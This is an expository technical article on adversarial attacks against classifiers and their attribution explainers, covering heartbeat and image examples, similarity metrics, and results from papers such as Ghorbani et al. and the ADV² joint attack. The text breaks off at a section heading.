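# Robustness evaluation of systems that output both predictions and explanations

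## What it means to attack a label and its explanation

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, it might label a photograph "dog" or "cat", or a heartbeat "normal" or "abnormal". Many classifiers come with an explainer, a method that scores each part of the input by its importance to the classifier's output. The full set of scores is an attribution, which software usually displays as a heatmap over the input. Together, the classifier and explainer form a coupled system with two outputs, the label and the attribution.

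Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, date the rise of research on label attacks from 2004. Attacks on the explanation are more recent, and it is usually harder to tell whether the changed output is wrong. Suppose someone alters a heartbeat recording by an amount no doctor would notice. If the label flips from normal to abnormal, the new label is wrong. A changed heatmap may also be wrong, or it may correctly show that the classifier now relies on a different part of the recording.

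A recording x of one heartbeat might contain 200 consecutive voltage readings. The classifier f computes a score for every class, and the label f(x) is the class with the highest score, in this example "normal". The explainer g produces an attribution g(f, x), a list of 200 scores, one per reading, that usually explains the winning class. Here it highlights readings 80 to 100, the narrow spike that appears when the heart's main chambers contract. A cardiologist would look there too, because the spike is wide in some abnormal beats. The explainer takes f as well as x because the same heartbeat can have different attributions under different classifiers. We write x′ for the recording after an attacker has altered it.

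### Where attributions come from

The simplest gradient-based explainer computes how fast the class score y changes as each reading changes, rᵢ = ∂y/∂xᵢ. This can miss readings that produced the score. Suppose the score rises with the height of the spike until the spike is 1 unit tall and then stays flat, and the spike in this recording is 2 units tall. A small change to the spike does not change the score, so its gradient is zero and the spike appears blank on the heatmap, even though the whole score came from it.

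Integrated Gradients repairs this. It starts from a baseline b, here a flat line of zeros, moves in a straight line from b to x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

rᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In the formula, f is the class score. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the spike, treated as a single feature, gets an attribution of 2 × ½ = 1. This equals the rise in the class score from the flat line to the real heartbeat. The attributions always add up to this difference, which is one reason people like the method.

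Perturbation-based explainers need only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients or internals. LIME, an early and popular one, makes a few hundred copies of the heartbeat with random readings set to zero, collects the classifier's score for each copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. SHAP does the same but chooses the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payout fairly among players. Here, the rule divides the classifier's score among the readings.

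The third family learns a mask, which gives each reading a number between 0 and 1 that sets how visible it is. An optimiser searches for a mask that hides as much of the recording as possible without changing the classifier's output, and whatever remains visible is the attribution. Some methods run this search separately for each input, while others train a second neural network once to produce the masks. TimeX++, one of the explainers attacked in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026), takes the second approach.

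These methods' results differ a lot, even without an attack. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) ran six explainers on four security classifiers and compared the ten features that each ranked highest (fifty for the classifier with the longest inputs). The overlap was often small. On a classifier that looks for vulnerabilities in source code, every explainer produced a different top ten. SHAP returned only zeros for one harmless Android app because its random changes never flipped the label, so the regression had nothing to fit. LEMNA, a perturbation-based method built for security data, gave noticeably different rankings for the same PDF file on two successive runs.

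If an explainer's output varies from run to run on the same clean heartbeat, some of the change between g(f, x) and g(f, x′) is not caused by the attack. A careful test would first run the explainer twice on x to measure how much the heatmap changes without an attack.

### What the attacker may do

An attacker with no limits could replace the recording with somebody else's, so every test sets a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to the input. The usual budget caps the change to each reading i at ε, so that |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε. If the spike is 1 millivolt tall and ε is 0.02 millivolts, the attacker may shift all 200 readings, but none by more than a fiftieth of the spike's height. Other budgets limit how many readings the attacker may change, or confine the changes to one stretch of the recording.

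Counting a flipped label as an error assumes that x′ is still, medically, the same normal heartbeat. This is very plausible when the budget ε is small. But if ε is large, the attacker may really have widened the spike, in which case both the label "abnormal" and a new heatmap could be correct.

Attackers also differ in what they can access. A white-box attacker knows the classifier's weights and how the explainer works, while a black-box attacker can only submit recordings and see the outputs. (The terms also describe explainers. LIME is a black-box explainer because it needs only the classifier's outputs, whatever the attacker knows.) Some attackers fall in between, such as one who has the classifier but doesn't know which explainer the hospital uses. Noppel and Wressnegger report in their survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") that not knowing the explainer makes an attack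 harder, because an attack on one explainer generally doesn't transfer to others, except to some degree within the same family. A system's score against an attack on Integrated Gradients is therefore weak evidence of how robust the same classifier is when paired with LIME.

Attackers can also tamper with the classifier, or with the whole system that produces the label and explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger cover all of these attacks but find that researchers have mostly studied changes to the input.

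The standard attack on the label is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to the input in the direction that raises the classifier's error, while keeping the total change within the budget. PGD is a useful baseline because it does not target the explanation, so any change to the heatmap is a side effect.

### Four outcomes

An attack can change the label, the attribution, both, or neither. Whether a change, or the lack of one, is a failure depends on the case.

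If a heartbeat is altered within a small budget, the label and explanation should both stay the same, and Noppel and Wressnegger don't count that as an attack. But this stability is easy to achieve. An explainer that highlighted readings 80 to 100 for every recording would pass any stability test and be useless. Leaving both outputs unchanged is also wrong when the input has changed in a way that matters, such as when the spike has widened.

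Now suppose the label stays at "normal" but the heatmap shifts to the flat stretch between beats. A prediction-preserving attack aims for this result. An evaluator can't tell from the changed heatmap alone whether the explainer or the classifier is at fault. If the classifier still relies on the spike, the explainer has failed. But the classifier may now be basing its decision on the altered readings in the flat stretch, in which case the heatmap is accurate and the weakness lies in the classifier. Baniecki and Biecek, describing an early attack of this kind on image classifiers, attribute the fragile explanations to the vulnerability of the neural network.

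An explanation-preserving attack instead flips the label to "abnormal" and leaves the heatmap on the spike. The label is wrong, but whether the heatmap is wrong again depends on what the classifier used. If the classifier used the spike but misjudged it, the heatmap is faithful, since a heatmap shows only which readings mattered, not how the classifier processed them. If the classifier was responding to tiny changes around reading 150, the heatmap is false. This error is particularly unhelpful because it makes a manipulated recording look like an ordinary one.

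In the remaining case, both outputs change, and this is where naive scoring is most misleading. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that when the predicted class changes, the explanation "answers a different question". The doctor was asking why this beat is normal and is now asking why it is abnormal, so a good explainer could well produce a different heatmap. PGD can change both outputs even when the attacker doesn't intend it to, and an evaluator who counts the changed heatmap as a second failure may be penalising the explainer for correctly explaining the new prediction. The case is different when the attacker chose the new heatmap. A dual attack, in the strict sense, steers both the label and the attribution to chosen values, for instance "abnormal" with a highlight on readings 30 to 50, where nothing in the recording supports the diagnosis.

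Each of the four cases is good or bad depending on whether the attribution still matches what the classifier did. Warnecke and colleagues build this criterion into their definition of a robust explainer as one whose output no adversarial perturbation can decouple from the prediction.

this is the right thing to ask for, but it is hard to measure, because nobody has an independent record of what the classifier used. Most tests therefore fall back on measuring whether the outputs moved.

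Measuring movement leads to a conflict between defences. If a hospital makes its heatmaps very stable, so that small changes to the recording hardly affect them, it stops a prediction-preserving attacker. But it also helps an explanation-preserving attacker, who wants the heatmap to stay the same while the label changes. The hospital could instead require the heatmap to change visibly whenever the label flips, but this helps an attacker who wants both outputs to change and doesn't care how. Noppel and Wressnegger call this a dilemma for the defender and arrange the competing requirements in a formal hierarchy. Noppel returns to the subject in a dissertation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026).

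### When a person sees all three

In *Adversarial Attacks in Explainable Machine Learning*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2025) work out what an attack must achieve when a person sees the input, the label and the explanation together. They compare the classifier's label with the true label and with the label the person would give, and they compare the classifier's explanation with the person's own reasons.

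An attack can do damage even when the label stays correct. If a bank's model rightly rejects a loan application but gives the wrong reason, the applicant may fix something that was never the problem. If a medical system gives a correct diagnosis with a wrong explanation, the patient may get the wrong treatment. An attacker might also make a fair model look discriminatory by making the heatmap highlight religion or race, or hide a real bias by making the explanation look acceptable.

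When the label is wrong, the attack's effect on a person depends heavily on which class the explanation fits. If it fits the wrong label, it appears to support the mistake, and Vadillo and colleagues regard this case as the most direct extension of the ordinary adversarial example. If it fits the true label, the person may find the heatmap reassuring but may also notice that it doesn't match the predicted label. An attacker can avoid this mismatch with an ambiguous explanation that could support either label. An explanation that fits a third class is the hardest to keep people from noticing, because the input, the predicted label and the explanation all correspond to different classes.

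The heartbeat example shows a weakness in the explanation-preserving attack. The attack changes the label to "abnormal" but leaves the heatmap on a spike that is plainly narrow and healthy. Because the heatmap hasn't moved, the attack gets a perfect similarity score, but a cardiologist would immediately be suspicious of the mismatch. A heatmap that moved to a slightly odd wobble after the spike would score worse but might deceive the cardiologist better.

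The observer's skill changes the attacker's task too. Someone with no training, such as a smartwatch owner, can be fooled by almost any combination of label and explanation. A person with moderate knowledge needs an explanation that fits the input's visible features or the displayed label. An expert will spot a plain error, so the attack has to rely on ambiguity. Where nobody has time to check, as in a self-driving car, the attacker can ignore the explanation and target only the label. Vadillo and colleagues reach these conclusions by reasoning through cases. How often each kind of attack would fool real cardiologists has to be tested empirically and can't be inferred from a similarity score between two heatmaps.

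### What the explanation is for

The same result can be good or bad depending on what the explanation is for. For example, an attack might flip the label to "abnormal" and shift the heatmap from the spike to readings 150 to 160, where the attacker's changes had their effect.

This heatmap should help a developer who is debugging the classifier. It is highly faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used to reach its output, and it shows the weakness. A heatmap that still highlighted the spike would have misled the developer about where the weakness was.

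The moved heatmap is useful to a cardiologist checking the diagnosis only if it reveals the mistake. The cardiologist needs an explanation that can be checked against medical knowledge, so the natural comparison is with the part of the input that an expert would mark as decisive. Here a wrong heatmap does harm even when the label is correct.

The third use is to detect attacks. A monitor could flag any recording whose heatmap looks unusual for its label. Attacks that change the heatmap help such a monitor, so the dangerous ones are those that leave it unchanged. Noppel and Wressnegger give the example of Februus, an image-recognition defence that uses heatmaps to locate backdoor triggers, which are patterns that an attacker has trained a model to respond to. An attacker who controls the heatmap can get past this defence. Noppel and Wressnegger also think that truly robust explanations could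 contribute a great deal to detection.

### Counting successes on ten heartbeats

An attack's purpose determines what counts as success. Suppose an explanation-preserving attack targets ten heartbeats, all of which the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The label condition is that the label changes, and the explanation condition is that the heatmap stays close to the original. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs that meet the success condition, which in most studies concerns only the label. One can compute a separate rate for the explanation in the same way. The joint success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack meets both conditions.

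Here are two imagined attacks, with a 1 wherever an attack meets the condition:

| Heartbeat | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A: label changed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Attack A: heatmap kept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Attack A: both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
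| Attack B: label changed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Attack B: heatmap kept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Attack B: both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

The two attacks have the same separate rates, but attack A's joint rate is three times attack B's. Most of attack B's explanation score comes from heartbeats 7 to 10, where it changed neither output but the unchanged heatmaps still counted as preserved. With separate rates of 60% each, the joint rate could be anything from 20% to 60%, and published averages can leave the joint rate similarly uncertain.

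This matters in practice because reporting label and explanation results separately is common in at least some of the literature. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, for example, lists the attack success rate (ASR) for the label in one column and three measures of explanation match in others.

The joint rate also requires both conditions to hold for the same x′. If one attack flips the label of heartbeat 1 and a second moves the heatmap without changing the label, the two attacks show that each output is vulnerable. They don't show that a single altered recording can control both outputs, which is harder for an attacker.

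Studies also differ in how they report closeness. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, notes in its catalogue of evaluation methods that they give either average distances or success rates against a preset threshold. The choice can change the result. Suppose similarity runs from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.8, and an attack averages 0.6 over the ten heartbeats. If every heatmap scores 0.6, the success rate is 0%. If six heatmaps score 1 and four score 0, the success rate is 60%.

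Measuring similarity also requires a reference explanation, which can be the clean attribution, a known correct mask, or a target that the attacker chose. Suppose the explainer had wrongly highlighted the flat stretch of heartbeat 1 even before the attack. If the attack leaves this heatmap unchanged, the heatmap scores 1 against the clean attribution and close to 0 against a correct mask.

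## Label held fixed, attribution changed: the first tests on image classifiers

Research on attacking explanations started with prediction-preserving attacks. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for pairs of photographs that look identical to a person and get the same label from a neural network, but have very different heatmaps. In one of their examples, a doctor uses a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy. If an invisible change to the image moves the heatmap, the doctor may cut in the wrong place even though the network's diagnosis is right.

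In the notation of the heartbeat example, with x now a photograph, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes

D(g(f, x), g(f, x + δ))

as large as possible, where D measures how much two heatmaps differ. No pixel may change by more than ε, and f(x + δ) must equal f(x).

The label condition works as a filter. An attack produces many candidate images, and Ghorbani and colleagues keep the one with the most altered heatmap among those that still have the original label. The labels stay the same because of this selection, so their stability isn't evidence that they are robust. An advantage of the filter is that every image in the averages meets the label condition, so there is no gap between separate and joint success rates.

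The main experiment used 512 randomly chosen photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, that the pretrained network SqueezeNet classified correctly. A second experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. The explainers were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues took the absolute value of every score and divided it by the total, so each heatmap sums to one and multiplying all the scores by the same factor doesn't count as a change.

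The attacks had three alternative goals: to reduce the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest, to move the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible, or to concentrate the heatmap in a region chosen in advance. The control shifted every pixel's value by ε, up or down at random.

### Measuring a changed heatmap

Take a photograph of a dog, divide it into six vertical strips, and suppose the explainer gives each strip one score. Here are an invented clean heatmap and three altered ones:

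| Strip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| P | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring parts that remain among the k highest. The top three strips are 1, 2 and 3 in the clean attribution and 4, 3 and 1 in P, so the top-3 overlap is 2/3.

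Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole order. If there are n parts and part i moves by cᵢ places, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σcᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

In P the strips move by 2, 3, 1, 3, 1 and 0 places. The squares of these shifts add up to 24, so ρ = 1 − 144/210 = 0.31. ρ would be 1 if the order were unchanged and −1 if it were reversed.

Kendall's rank correlation is based on pairs of strips instead. P keeps 9 of the 15 pairs in their original order and reverses 6, so the correlation is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.20.

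The centre of mass, the average position weighted by score, moves from 2.58 in the clean heatmap to 3.13 in P, a shift of about half a strip. The last column of the next table gives the Euclidean (ℓ2) distance between the two lists of scores.

| Heatmap | Top-3 overlap | Spearman | Kendall | Centre shift | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 67% | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Q | 100% | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
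| R | 67% | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

P and R have the same top-3 overlap, although R has hardly changed. P and Q have the same Kendall correlation, although Q still highlights the same three strips. Reporting only one of these columns can make two quite different attacks look equally strong.

Papers also use the same name for different measures. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the Kendall formula above. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), which concerns provable limits on how far an attribution can change, describes Kendall's correlation as the proportion of pairs that keep their order. For P, that proportion is 0.60, three times the value given by the formula.

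### What the attacks did

On ImageNet, adding random noise at ε = 8 (presumably on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale) changed which pixels scored highest. On average, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for all three explainers. Ghorbani and colleagues observed, however, that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the heatmaps. A heatmap can therefore look much the same to a person even when the overlap is only 30%, so an attack's overlap score means little without the score for random noise as a comparison.

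The deliberate attacks changed the heatmaps far more than noise did. The attacks on the top pixels and on the centre of mass had similar effects on overlap and rank correlation, but the centre-of-mass attack changed the heatmaps more visibly. Of the measures tried, the shift in the centre of mass agreed best with the authors' own impression of how much a heatmap had changed. That impression is subjective and does not replace a study with users.

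In one targeted attack, a photograph kept its correct label, "trailer truck", while the heatmap moved to a cloud above the truck. Targeted attacks have no average result because each one needs its own target region. Integrated Gradients was the hardest explainer to attack, and the small CIFAR-10 images were more robust than the ImageNet ones.

The problem extends beyond heatmaps to influence functions, which explain a prediction by listing the training examples that mattered most to it. On a task of telling roses from sunflowers, an attack with ε = 8 left on average only two of the original five most influential training images in the top five.

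### Curvature

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made heatmaps match a target of their choice. The reference explanation is therefore the attacker's target, and an attack succeeds when the heatmap gets close to it. In one example, the target was a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated". Dombrowski and colleagues attacked six explainers on a VGG-16 network, using 100 random ImageNet images for each.

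They also required the whole list of class probabilities, not just the label, to stay nearly constant. The median change was around 0.001, and every image kept its class. They did not cap the change to each pixel in advance, but measured afterwards how similar the altered images were to the originals.

How can a heatmap change completely when the output doesn't? Consider a function of two variables:

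f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(100x₂)

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(100x₂) has a steady slope in x₁ and a very fine ripple in x₂. Its gradient is (1, cos 100x₂). At (1, 0), the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1), so the heatmap gives each variable half the credit. At the nearby point (0.99, 0.0157), the slope has lowered the output by 0.01 and the ripple has raised it by 0.01, so the output is still 1. But the gradient is now (1, 0), so x₁ gets all the credit.

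The points where f equals 1 form a curve, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. The curve bends so tightly that the gradient's direction turns by 45 degrees in a step of less than 0.02. An image classifier has the same geometry in many more dimensions, with a surface of constant output in place of the curve.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on the turning. If n(p) is the gradient at p, scaled to length one, then for two nearby points p and q with the same output,

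‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ λ × d(p, q)

where λ is the largest curvature of the surface nearby and d is the distance along it. In the ripple example λ is 100 and d is about 0.019, so the limit is 1.9. The actual change is 0.77. Since two arrows of length one can never differ by more than 2, a limit of 1.9 rules out almost nothing. A low curvature guarantees a stable gradient, but a high one doesn't prove that an attack exists.

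The theorem covers networks built from softplus units, which are smooth. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which produce flat pieces joined at sharp kinks, where the curvature is infinite. This suggests computing the heatmap on a copy of the network with its kinks rounded off, while leaving the classifier unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues found that enough rounding recovered the original heatmaps from manipulated images. Heatmaps computed this way were also considerably more robust to direct attacks.

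Ghorbani and colleagues had already traced the problem to non-linearity, and noted that it gets worse with more pixels because many tiny changes add up. Their simplest worked case is a score of the form S = h(w·x), a weighted sum passed through a curve. An attack can change the size of this score's gradient a lot, but it scales every pixel's score by the same factor, so the ranking and the normalised heatmap stay the same. The case therefore explains why gradients are sensitive, but not why the rankings were reshuffled in the experiments. The curvature argument correctly implies that the ranking stays fixed here, because the surfaces of constant output in such a model are flat.

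### Is the explainer at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network rather than to the explainers. A gradient measures how sensitive the network is at one exact point, and they point out that it does so correctly at both the original and the altered image. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based explainers, reports the same conclusion from other research.

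*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the best evidence for this side, arguing that an unchanged label is a very weak guarantee that the model's reasoning stayed the same. A two-class model that reasoned at random would still repeat its label half the time.

To test this, they needed a model whose reasons were visible without an explainer, so they trained one with two stages. The first stage picks out a fifth of the words in a film review, and the second judges the review from those words alone. They then changed 10% of the words while keeping the meaning similar, and searched for versions that kept the label but made the first stage choose different words. For 31.8% of the reviews, they found a version whose chosen words had no overlap with the original choice, even counting synonyms as the same word. Changing 20% of the words raised the figure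 to 50.5%.

An explainer that gave the same attribution for both versions of such a review would be wrong. That seems to me a decisive reason not to treat every changed heatmap as the explainer's failure. It doesn't show how often the networks in the image experiments actually changed which features they relied on, because Ju and colleagues searched for the worst case in a text model built for the purpose.

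There is also a good case that the explainers are part of the problem. Ju and colleagues report that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola regard stability under small changes as a crucial property of any attribution method. The image results give some support to the case against the explainers, because on the same network, Integrated Gradients was harder to attack than the plain gradient, and smoothing the explainer helped without any change to the classifier. Neither should happen if the network were the whole problem.

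For the ripple function, the plain gradient at (1, 0) is correct, but it gives half the credit to a variable that can never move the output by more than 0.01 in either direction. Integrated Gradients, starting from (0, 0), gives scores of (1, 0) before the attack and (0.99, 0.01) after it. Integrated Gradients is far better for finding which variable produced the output, while the plain gradient is better for finding how an attacker could nudge it. Much of the dispute over blame arises because people don't say which of these purposes an explainer is for.

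Some researchers try to separate the explainer's fragility from the network's. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes measures that divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, in the network's internal representation, or in its logits (raw class scores). Suppose an attack changes the heatmap by 40%. If the internal representation also changed by 40%, the ratio is 1, and the heatmap may just reflect the change in the network. If the representation changed by only 2%, the ratio is 20, and the explainer looks much more likely to be the source of the fragility.

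Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, instead redefine which inputs count as similar. Two images must be close both as images and in the logit of the predicted class. The score is the average distance between the original heatmap and the heatmaps of similar images. The logit condition is needed because images that look alike can be classified differently. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the copies with random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% of those with noise of up to 0.06.

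This condition is stricter than an unchanged label, but I doubt it separates the explainer's behaviour from the network's. The images that Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated would probably meet it, since the network's outputs for them barely changed. So would the two points on the ripple, where the output is identical but the local behaviour is completely different. Ratios based on internal representations are more relevant, but they can only show that something inside the network changed, not whether it was the reason for the label.

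### The choice of distance can reverse the verdict

If the D that an attack maximises doesn't match the measure that the evaluator reports, the system can look much more robust than it is. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) studies this problem for the top k features, on the grounds that most users see only these.

They give an example with six features of a person, such as savings and income. Of two altered explanations, the one closer to the original in ℓ2 distance kept only two of the top three features, while the more distant one kept all three. Heatmaps R and Q above show how this can happen.

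They then ran two attacks on the same models, both required to preserve the prediction. One was designed to push top features below the rest, and the other to maximize the ℓ2 distance. The table shows the percentage of top-k features that stayed in the top k after each attack. Adult is a table with 28 features per person, and ADHD is a set of graphs with 6,555 features. The explainer for both is the plain gradient. ROCT is a set of medical images, but its explanations rank 512 neurons in a late layer by how strongly they respond, rather than ranking pixels. R2ET is the training method proposed in the paper.

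| Dataset and model | Attack on the ranking | Attack on the ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, undefended | 87.6 | 87.7 |
| Adult, adversarial training | 68.4 | 91.4 |
| ADHD, undefended | 45.5 | 81.1 |
| ADHD, R2ET | 71.6 | 91.3 |
| ROCT, undefended | 71.9 | 77.7 |
| ROCT, R2ET | 79.3 | 70.9 |

In the ADHD rows, the undefended model keeps four fifths of its top features under the distance attack, but an attack that targets the ranking can displace more than half of them. An evaluator who used only the distance attack would therefore overstate how stable the model's explanations are.

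On the Adult dataset, adversarial training (training a model on attacked inputs) appears to help under the distance attack but does a lot of harm under the ranking attack.

Chen and colleagues conclude that distance attacks overstate robustness, and this is right for most of their models. On ROCT, however, the distance attack displaced more of the top neurons than the ranking attack did for every model except the undefended one. I would therefore run both attacks and report the worse result.

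Their own measure, ranking thickness, starts with the gap in score between a top-k feature and a feature outside the top k. It averages this gap along straight lines from the input to nearby altered inputs, and then over all such pairs of features. For a model trained with R2ET on COMPAS, another small table of personal records, thickness had a correlation of 0.89 with the number of steps an attacker needed to swap the first pair. Curvature, measured by how fast the gradient changes, had a correlation of only 0.06. Curvature is thus only part of what makes a ranking fragile. A slight turn of the gradient is enough to swap two features with nearly equal scores, while features with very different scores can keep their order even when the gradient turns a lot.

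Top-k overlap has its own weakness on images. If the highlighted pixels form a thin line along a dog's back, moving the line by one pixel can reduce the overlap to zero, though nobody would notice the difference. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) therefore propose measures that account for pixel location in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020) make a different adjustment in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*. When they train networks to resist the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues, they penalize a given change more heavily on a pixel that mattered a lot to begin with.

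### What the 2026 checklist asks for

With so many choices affecting the score, a reader needs to know which ones an evaluator made. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It asks authors to report:

1. the model and the exact output being explained, such as a logit or a probability
2. what counts as a feature, and any processing of the heatmap before display
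3. the baseline
4. what it means for a feature to be absent, or how the explainer perturbs inputs
5. the path or sampling method
6. which mathematical properties the explainer satisfies
7. the number of samples, random seeds and uncertainty
8. whether the heatmap changes when someone randomises the model's weights or the training labels
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
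10. known ways the explainer fails in this setting

Several items on the list would help a reader of the image experiments. For instance, taking absolute values hides a change of sign, so the second item can affect whether an attack appears to succeed. However, the list has no separate item for the attacker's budget, the attacker's goal or the condition on the label, so a study could follow it and still leave out what a reader needs to interpret an attack.

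The survey's summary of the older results also needs correcting. It credits Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues with showing that small perturbations can change attributions by an amount that "can be made arbitrarily large", but neither paper shows this. Dombrowski and colleagues' theorem gives an upper limit on the change, and both papers normalise their heatmaps, which caps how far two of them can differ. Dombrowski and colleagues did show by experiment that an attacker can bring a heatmap close to an arbitrary target. The summary also lists Grad-CAM, a popular explainer for image networks, among the methods covered, but neither paper tested it.

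### Attacks that change the label

All of these tests exclude attacks that aim for a wrong label. Ghorbani and colleagues discard any candidate image whose label changes, and Dombrowski and colleagues penalise any change in the output. A classifier could therefore do very well on these tests and still be easy to fool. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that most changes the heatmap and the direction that most changes the prediction. They describe the two kinds of fragility as potentially orthogonal, so resistance to one attack is poor evidence of resistance to the other.

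The similarity measures can't detect a changed label, since an unchanged heatmap gets a perfect score on all of them even if the label has flipped from "dog" to "cat". ADV², an attack on image classifiers, is designed to change the label while keeping the heatmap the same.

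## Label changed, attribution kept: the joint attack on image classifiers

When PGD changes an image's label, it usually disturbs the heatmap too, so a person who checks the heatmap may notice the attack. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018; presented at USENIX Security 2020) tested this safeguard with ADV², which searches for a single altered image that has both a wrong label and a heatmap of the attacker's choice. Later work on joint attacks has copied its objective and scoring method.

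### The objective

The attacker picks a wrong class c and a target heatmap m, then looks for the image x′ that minimises

−log p_c(x′) + λ ‖g(f, x′) − m‖²

while changing no pixel by more than ε.

In the first term, p_c(x′) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c. The term is 4.6 when this probability is 1%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 0.01 when it is 99%. Once the classifier is confident in the wrong class, the term can hardly get any smaller, and any further improvement has to come from the heatmap.

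The second term sums the squared differences between the heatmap of x′ and the target heatmap over all pixels. The weight λ sets how much this term counts relative to the first. With λ = 0.204, the value Zhang and colleagues used for one explainer, cutting the summed squared difference by 10 improves the attack's objective about as much as raising the probability of the wrong class from 10% to 77%. They chose a different λ for each explainer, so a comparison between explainers partly reflects how well they tuned the attack on each one.

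The budget was ε = 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Ghorbani and colleagues used the same budget in their tests.

ADV² is an explanation-preserving attack if m is the clean heatmap, and a dual attack in the strict sense if m is anything else. Either way, the objective is a sum, and a low sum doesn't guarantee that x′ meets both conditions. The image can be misclassified but have a heatmap that matches m poorly, or match m perfectly but still be classified correctly. An evaluator therefore has to check both the label and the heatmap of every image.

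### What the attack did to four explainers

Zhang and colleagues attacked two classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, each on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it had classified correctly. The attacker knew everything about the classifier and the explainer, and had to reach a wrong class picked at random. There were four explainers:

- GRAD is the plain gradient, with the signs removed.
- CAM (class activation mapping) uses the classifier's last convolutional layer, which records how strongly each of many learned patterns appears in each area of the image. CAM adds up these records, giving more weight to the patterns that count most towards the class.
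- MASK searches, separately for each image, for a small area that lowers the class probability when noise replaces it.
- RTS (real-time saliency) trains a second network once to produce masks for any image.

The next table gives the label results for ADV², followed by the average difference per pixel between the clean and attacked heatmaps on ResNet-50. PGD changed the label every time.

| Explainer | Label ASR, ResNet-50 | Label ASR, DenseNet-169 | Heatmap change, PGD | Heatmap change, ADV² |
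|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 100% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM | 100% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| MASK | 98% | 96% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

So the second goal cost the attacker almost nothing on the label. The heatmaps moved far less than under PGD, especially for RTS.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on a competition-winning classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. The heatmaps again stayed close to the clean ones, and Zhang and colleagues call the two visually indiscernible. They don't report asking a dermatologist, who might notice that an unchanged heatmap doesn't fit the new diagnosis.

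The attack could also be adapted to evade a detector that doesn't use heatmaps. Feature squeezing simplifies an image, for example by blurring it slightly, and flags the image if the classifier's prediction changes. With one kind of blurring, it caught 97% of PGD images and 99% of ADV² images. After Zhang and colleagues adapted ADV² to this detector, it caught 17% of the images made for MASK and 3% of those made for RTS, and the heatmaps were about as close to the originals as before. A different kind of smoothing still caught about half of the adapted MASK images.

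### Intersection over union

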